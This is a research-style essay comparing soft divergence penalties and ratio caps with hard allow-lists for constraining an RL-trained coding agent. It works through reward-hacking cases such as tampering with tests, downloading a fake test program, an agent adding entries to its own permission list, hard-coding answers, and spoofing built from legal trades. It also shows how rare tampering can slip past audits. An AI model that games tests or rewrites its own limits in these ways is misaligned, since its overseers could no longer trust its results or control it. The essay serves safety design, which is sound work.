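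## Soft penalties and hard lists against the same optimizer

The designers of the coding agent could train it on its reward while limiting how far it may move from a reference policy. Or they could give it a hard list of three permitted actions (read any file in the project, edit any file in the project, run the tests) and block everything else. Either way, the optimizer searches for the highest-scoring behaviour that the rule allows.

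### The argument for a soft boundary

The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can list every acceptable act in advance.
2. Loopholes in a reward are usually rare under a reference that imitates competent people.
3. A soft rule makes rare behaviour expensive or limits how common it can become.
4. Ordinary solutions therefore win, unless a loophole earns far more.

A hard list can permit whole categories of action, so it doesn't need to name every acceptable program, which nobody could do. An entry for editing files, for example, covers every program the agent could write. Reference policies have gaps too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a divergence penalty gets close to the best true performance only if the reference or the proxy is fairly good. Otherwise a strong penalty holds the policy to mediocre behaviour, and a weak one lets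 it exploit the proxy's errors. Designers who can't list good behaviour therefore depend on the reference already containing it.

Loopholes are rare under the reference only if people seldom use them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers. The reference gives one worthless answer half the time, and the proxy scores that answer highest, at 0.90. At a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the worthless answer 89% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.09, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is less than half a nat.

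Designers have a good chance of catching this kind of error before training. The proxy in the example has a correlation of about −0.43 with the true reward on the reference policy's answers, so it fails Laidlaw and colleagues' test for a reasonable proxy. Anyone who graded a few dozen of those answers by hand would probably notice the negative correlation.

The weakest part of the argument is how small the penalty on rare acts is. Cohen and colleagues criticize KL limits on other grounds, but they give the basic case for them, which is that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference remain very unlikely. However, a limit of 1 nat lets the agent tamper with its tests in up to 15.5% of tries when the reference does so once in 10,000. An act would have to be astronomically rare under the reference for such a limit to keep it very unlikely.

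The conclusion is safest when the reward is pass-or-fail, because a loophole then can't earn more than honest work.

### The argument for a hard list

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. No reward can buy an act that is off the list.
2. People can read the list and check it.
3. The list stays the same while training changes the policy.
4. The designers therefore know the limits of what the agent can do, whatever the reward turns out to encourage.

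As long as the block holds, the agent can't take a blocked act, no matter how high the reward. But if the designers keep the list in a settings file inside the project, an agent that may edit any file in the project can add entries to its own list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, raise a similar objection to quantilizers, which have no special reason to preserve their own rule when they improve themselves or build new agents. A block that the operating system enforces from outside the agent is much more robust than one that relies on the agent's training. Among the listed acts, however, the agent always takes the one that scores highest, even if the margin is tiny.

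Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for rules that people can check. A model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the requirement too, but it can pass for routine tuning. The three also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit it with 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes for the adjustments.

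Their argument supports any stated limit, including a KL budget. In the coding agent example, the weight needed to hold the optimal policy at 1 nat from the reference depends on how much more tampering earns than an honest fix. It is 0.25 if the difference is 0.5, 0.31 if it is 1.5, and 0.76 if it is 5. Designers who don't know about the loophole can't know which weight they need. Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. Distance from a reference policy may be one of these quantities, since nobody can say why 1 nat should be acceptable and 2 nats should not.

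It is also easier to read a list than to work out everything it allows. Each of the three entries is clear on its own, but together they let the agent rewrite its own tests.

A soft boundary drifts if developers reset the reference, while the text of a list stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues showed that ten resets are equivalent to a penalty ten times weaker. But the effect of an unchanged list can grow. If a colleague adds a script that publishes the software whenever a certain file changes, permission to edit files also becomes permission to publish. People also lengthen lists that get in their way. Laidlaw and colleagues' objection that constraints move the difficulty from the reward to the constraints applies each time someone asks for another entry.

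### Five rules on the same cases

The table shows how often a perfect optimizer would perform a particular act under each rule. The reference fails about 70% of the time, earning a reward of 0, and writes an ordinary honest fix 30% of the time, earning 1. The act earns 2.5, except in the last row, where its reward grows without bound. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. The KL budget of 1 nat and the ratio cap of 10 apply to the whole task, and the support limit excludes any single step that the reference takes less than 1% of the time.

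| Act | Reference | KL penalty | KL budget | Ratio cap | Support limit | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, rare and unlisted | 0.01% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| The same harm, by editing a file | 0.01% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful, in four common steps | 0.01% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Good but novel | 0.0001% | 92% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0 | 100% |
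| Harmful, rare and unlisted, with unbounded reward | 0.01% | 100% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can download an altered test program that reports success whatever the code does. The hard list blocks this because it has no entry for downloads. The support limit blocks it because the reference policy does it too rarely. The KL penalty for the download is 0.92, but the reward is 1.5 higher than for an honest fix, so the agent nearly always does it. Under the KL budget and the ratio cap, the agent mostly makes honest fixes but still sometimes tampers.

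If the agent can get the same result by editing a test file, the soft rules give the same figures as before, because they depend on how rare an act is, not on how it is described. The hard list now permits the tampering, and the agent does it every time. The designers can amend the entry to exclude the test folder, but only if they think of it.

Next, suppose the harm takes four steps, and the reference takes each one with probability 1 in 10 after taking the step before. KL divergences add up along the sequence, so both KL rules treat the four steps as one act of probability 1 in 10,000. The support limit and the hard list check each step separately and allow all four. The ratio cap works only if it covers the whole task, since a cap of 10 on each step would let the agent complete the sequence every time. A KL budget of 1 nat per step would let the agent complete it up to 23% of the time.

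*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves a general bound for caps on single steps. If a trusted policy breaks a safety rule in at most a fraction ε of episodes, and a new policy never makes any action more than α times likelier, the new policy breaks the rule in at most ε · α^T of episodes of T steps. With ε at one in 10,000 and α at 1.1, the bound is about 1.2% for 50 steps. For 100 steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It takes about 46,000 trial episodes without a violation to show with 99% confidence that ε is that low. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very conservative in long episodes and recommend relying on it mainly for short ones.

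In a simulated stock market, a short list of legal actions did not prevent an illegal combination of them. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built trading agents with at most six actions, such as buying at the current price, bidding slightly below it, selling, and cancelling open orders. US law forbids spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, for instance to create a false appearance of demand. An agent trained only to make a profit discovered spoofing by itself. It would typically buy shares, place three bids below the best price, sell, and cancel the three bids. The same eight orders in another sequence can be innocent.

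Before this, Byrd had trained a network to recognize spoofing in sequences of 20 actions, using examples from a trader he had programmed to spoof. He used the network's output either to reduce the profit-seeking agent's reward or to make suspicious actions less likely. The agent stayed profitable and avoided spoofing, although spoofing would have earned more. This remedy adds a soft penalty on sequences to a hard list of actions. It depends on labelled examples of the harm, which Byrd could generate only because he already knew what spoofing looks like.

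Now suppose the unusual act is good, such as an excellent repair that the reference would write once in a million tries. The KL penalty allows it 92% of the time because, as with tampering, the high reward outweighs the penalty. The ratio cap and the support limit practically exclude it. The hard list allows it freely because the repair needs only file edits, but would block it if it needed one unlisted tool. None of the five rules distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. Prinster and colleagues come closest, because they set the cap using records of which actions broke a constraint.

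Finally, suppose the reward for the downloaded test program grows without bound. The fixed KL penalty fails completely. The KL budget limits tampering to 15.5%, and the ratio cap limits it to 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a reward of a million for the act would raise the average reward to about 1,000, which should alert anyone who looks. The support limit and the hard list block the act however large the reward. But if the agent could do the same thing by editing a file, the hard list would allow it every time, whatever the reward.

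### When the two kinds of rule coincide

A KL budget or a ratio cap becomes a hard list if the reference gives zero probability to everything off the list and the limit is loose enough that the agent can perform any listed act every time. Let p be the smallest probability that the reference gives to a listed act. A policy that always performs this act has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference and a probability ratio of 1/p. A KL budget of at least ln(1/p), or a cap of at least 1/p, therefore excludes nothing on the list.

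Conversely, any list of n acts is equivalent to a reference that gives each act a probability of 1/n. With 20 permitted commands, a KL budget of ln 20 (3.0 nats) or a ratio cap of 20 reproduces the list exactly. A tighter limit still excludes everything off the list but forces the agent to choose partly at random. A job of 100 commands needs a budget of 300 nats. A KL penalty approaches the list as its weight goes to zero but never reaches it, because it leaves every entry some probability.

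The penalty is infinite only for acts to which the reference policy assigns a probability of exactly zero. For a language model, Wahi notes, this requires the software that picks the tokens to exclude some of them, which turns the reference into a hard list of tokens. But if the training program replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite number to avoid an error, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for an excluded act.

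The equal weights apply to the list's entries, not to the individual actions each entry covers. In the three-entry list, editing a file has a probability of 1/3, but the list doesn't distinguish one edit from another. A reference policy does, because it gives most of its probability to the edits programmers usually make. This is the main practical difference between a broad hard list and a soft one.

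### How the failures differ

When a hard list fails, it usually fails completely. If a harmful act fits the wording of an entry, or the agent can assemble it from several entries, an optimizer will do it every time the reward favours it. This does much more harm than a ratio cap that holds tampering at 0.1% of tasks, but it is easier to notice. An agent that tampers on every task will be found in the first audit, while someone who inspects 100 random tasks under the cap has only about a 10% chance of seeing any tampering.

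A KL penalty fails by degrees, but the failure can worsen sharply, as in the earlier jump in tampering from 5% to 88%. Demski and Garrabrant have a similar worry about quantilizers. Raising the level of risk the designer accepts seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly quite suddenly.

A soft penalty also fails when the reference itself contains the unwanted behaviour. If programmers routinely look up old solutions, so will the agent, and strengthening the penalty cannot lower the rate below the reference's own. The remedy is to change the reference. *Countdown-Code* tests this with models that could cheat by editing a test file. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the data used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training, and the true reward reached about 0.78. The researchers had to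 identify the cheating examples, but only once.

When a hard list fails, someone can find the entry responsible and reword it. This fix is easy to explain to a colleague or a regulator, but the optimizer will then search for another harmful act that the new wording allows. When a soft rule fails, it may be hard even to say what went wrong, because the penalty on the harmful act was just too small or the reference policy made the act too likely.

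### A published comparison of hard and soft limits

The closest published comparison comes from offline reinforcement learning, in work on improving a known baseline policy using a fixed set of records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a hard rule for actions that appear too few times in the records for a given situation. The new policy must give these actions the same probability as the baseline does, but it can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions. A hard list would instead forbid the rarely recorded actions.

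Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this all-or-nothing test with a budget in each situation s:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where π_b is the baseline and e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about the action. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so an action that appears 100 times costs half as much to change as one that appears 25 times. The hard rule is a special case, in which e is infinite for rarely recorded actions and ε/2 for the rest. The changes in probability never add up to more than 2, so well-recorded actions can then change freely.

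In their experiments on random worlds with 50 situations and four actions, the soft rule did significantly better than the hard rule, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with 300 training runs per setting, it did better on average and in the worst 10%, and was less sensitive to its settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a higher average than either rule in the random worlds but was unsafe there. The soft rule's theoretical guarantee is weaker. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) repeats this point but agrees that the soft rule safely finds better policies.

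The experiment used a correct reward throughout and tested protection against errors from having too few records. More records reduce such errors, so it makes sense to loosen the limit as they accumulate. But more records don't reduce errors in the reward. A loophole that appears 1,000 times in the records would count as well understood, and the soft rule would let the agent use it more freely than rare behaviour.

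Dai et al. and Ono et al. compared a support limit with a KL penalty in language models. Their experiments are closer to reward hacking, but the results were mixed, and the hard boundary came from a model's probabilities, not from a list people had written. A fair test would give one optimizer the same flawed reward under a written list and under several soft limits, and measure both harm and useful work.

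### A hard limit with a price inside it

Designers can also combine the two by applying a soft rule within a hard limit. For the coding agent, file permissions could stop it from changing the tests. Suppose the best remaining loophole is to write the expected answers directly into the program, which the reference policy does once in 1,000 tries. If the reward is pass-or-fail, a KL penalty keeps this at about 0.3% of attempts, while under the hard limit alone the optimizer can settle on whichever method is easier to learn. If the loophole earns 0.5 more reward than an honest fix, its share rises to 33% under a penalty weight of 0.1. With a ratio cap of 10 in place of the penalty, it stays at 1% or less.

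Wahi recommends both kinds of control because hard limits can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularization. For example, an agent that can't see stored answers can't copy them, however its developers optimize it. In the five-answer example, removing the overrated worthless answer and picking the best-scoring remaining one would raise the true reward to 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the reference, but developers would have to know which answer to remove.

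Several tested systems already combine a soft penalty with a hard limit. The Diplomacy agents chose only among legal orders and used a human reference to weigh them, although the rules defined the game and were not meant to prevent harm. Dai and colleagues kept an ordinary KL penalty alongside their support limit for language models. Prinster and colleagues apply a cap from outside the policy to filter its behaviour, whatever penalty, if any, its developers used in training. The user can tighten or loosen the cap without retraining.

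*IR³* (2026) describes a method that splits a language model's learned reward into a part that reflects what the designers want and a part that rewards hacking, then retrains the model on the wanted part with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. One version also sets a ceiling on the hacking part, enforced by a multiplier that rises when the model exceeds the ceiling and falls otherwise. Because the ceiling applies to an average, the model may still hack occasionally. The ceiling also covers only the kinds of hacking the method identified.

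*Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 forum post by a researcher writing as TurnTrout, proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the agent has a list of permitted changes to objects and is penalized for any other change. The penalty is proportional to how much the change alters the agent's beliefs about what an object is. Turning a vase into fragments is not on the list, so the agent walks around the vase. In 100 random grid worlds with reasonable levels of sensor noise, this agent had no side effects, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

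TurnTrout argues that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. That depends on the penalty, since a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. TurnTrout also describes ways around the list. An agent might cause damage so slowly that the program wrongly classifies it as sensor noise, or wipe a hard drive with a magnet, which changes no object's category. An agent that came to represent a floor as separate tiles would no longer count removing one as breaking the floor.

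A hard list also changes the reference that the soft rule uses. If a list excludes 99% of the reference's probability and the designers rescale the rest to add up to 1, every remaining act becomes 100 times likelier before training starts. A ratio cap of 10 on the rescaled reference then lets an act become 1,000 times likelier than in the original human data. Designers who add a strict list to an existing cap should therefore measure the cap against the original probabilities, if the remaining acts have enough probability to meet it. With only 1% left, a cap of 10 cannot be met, and the smallest workable cap is 100.
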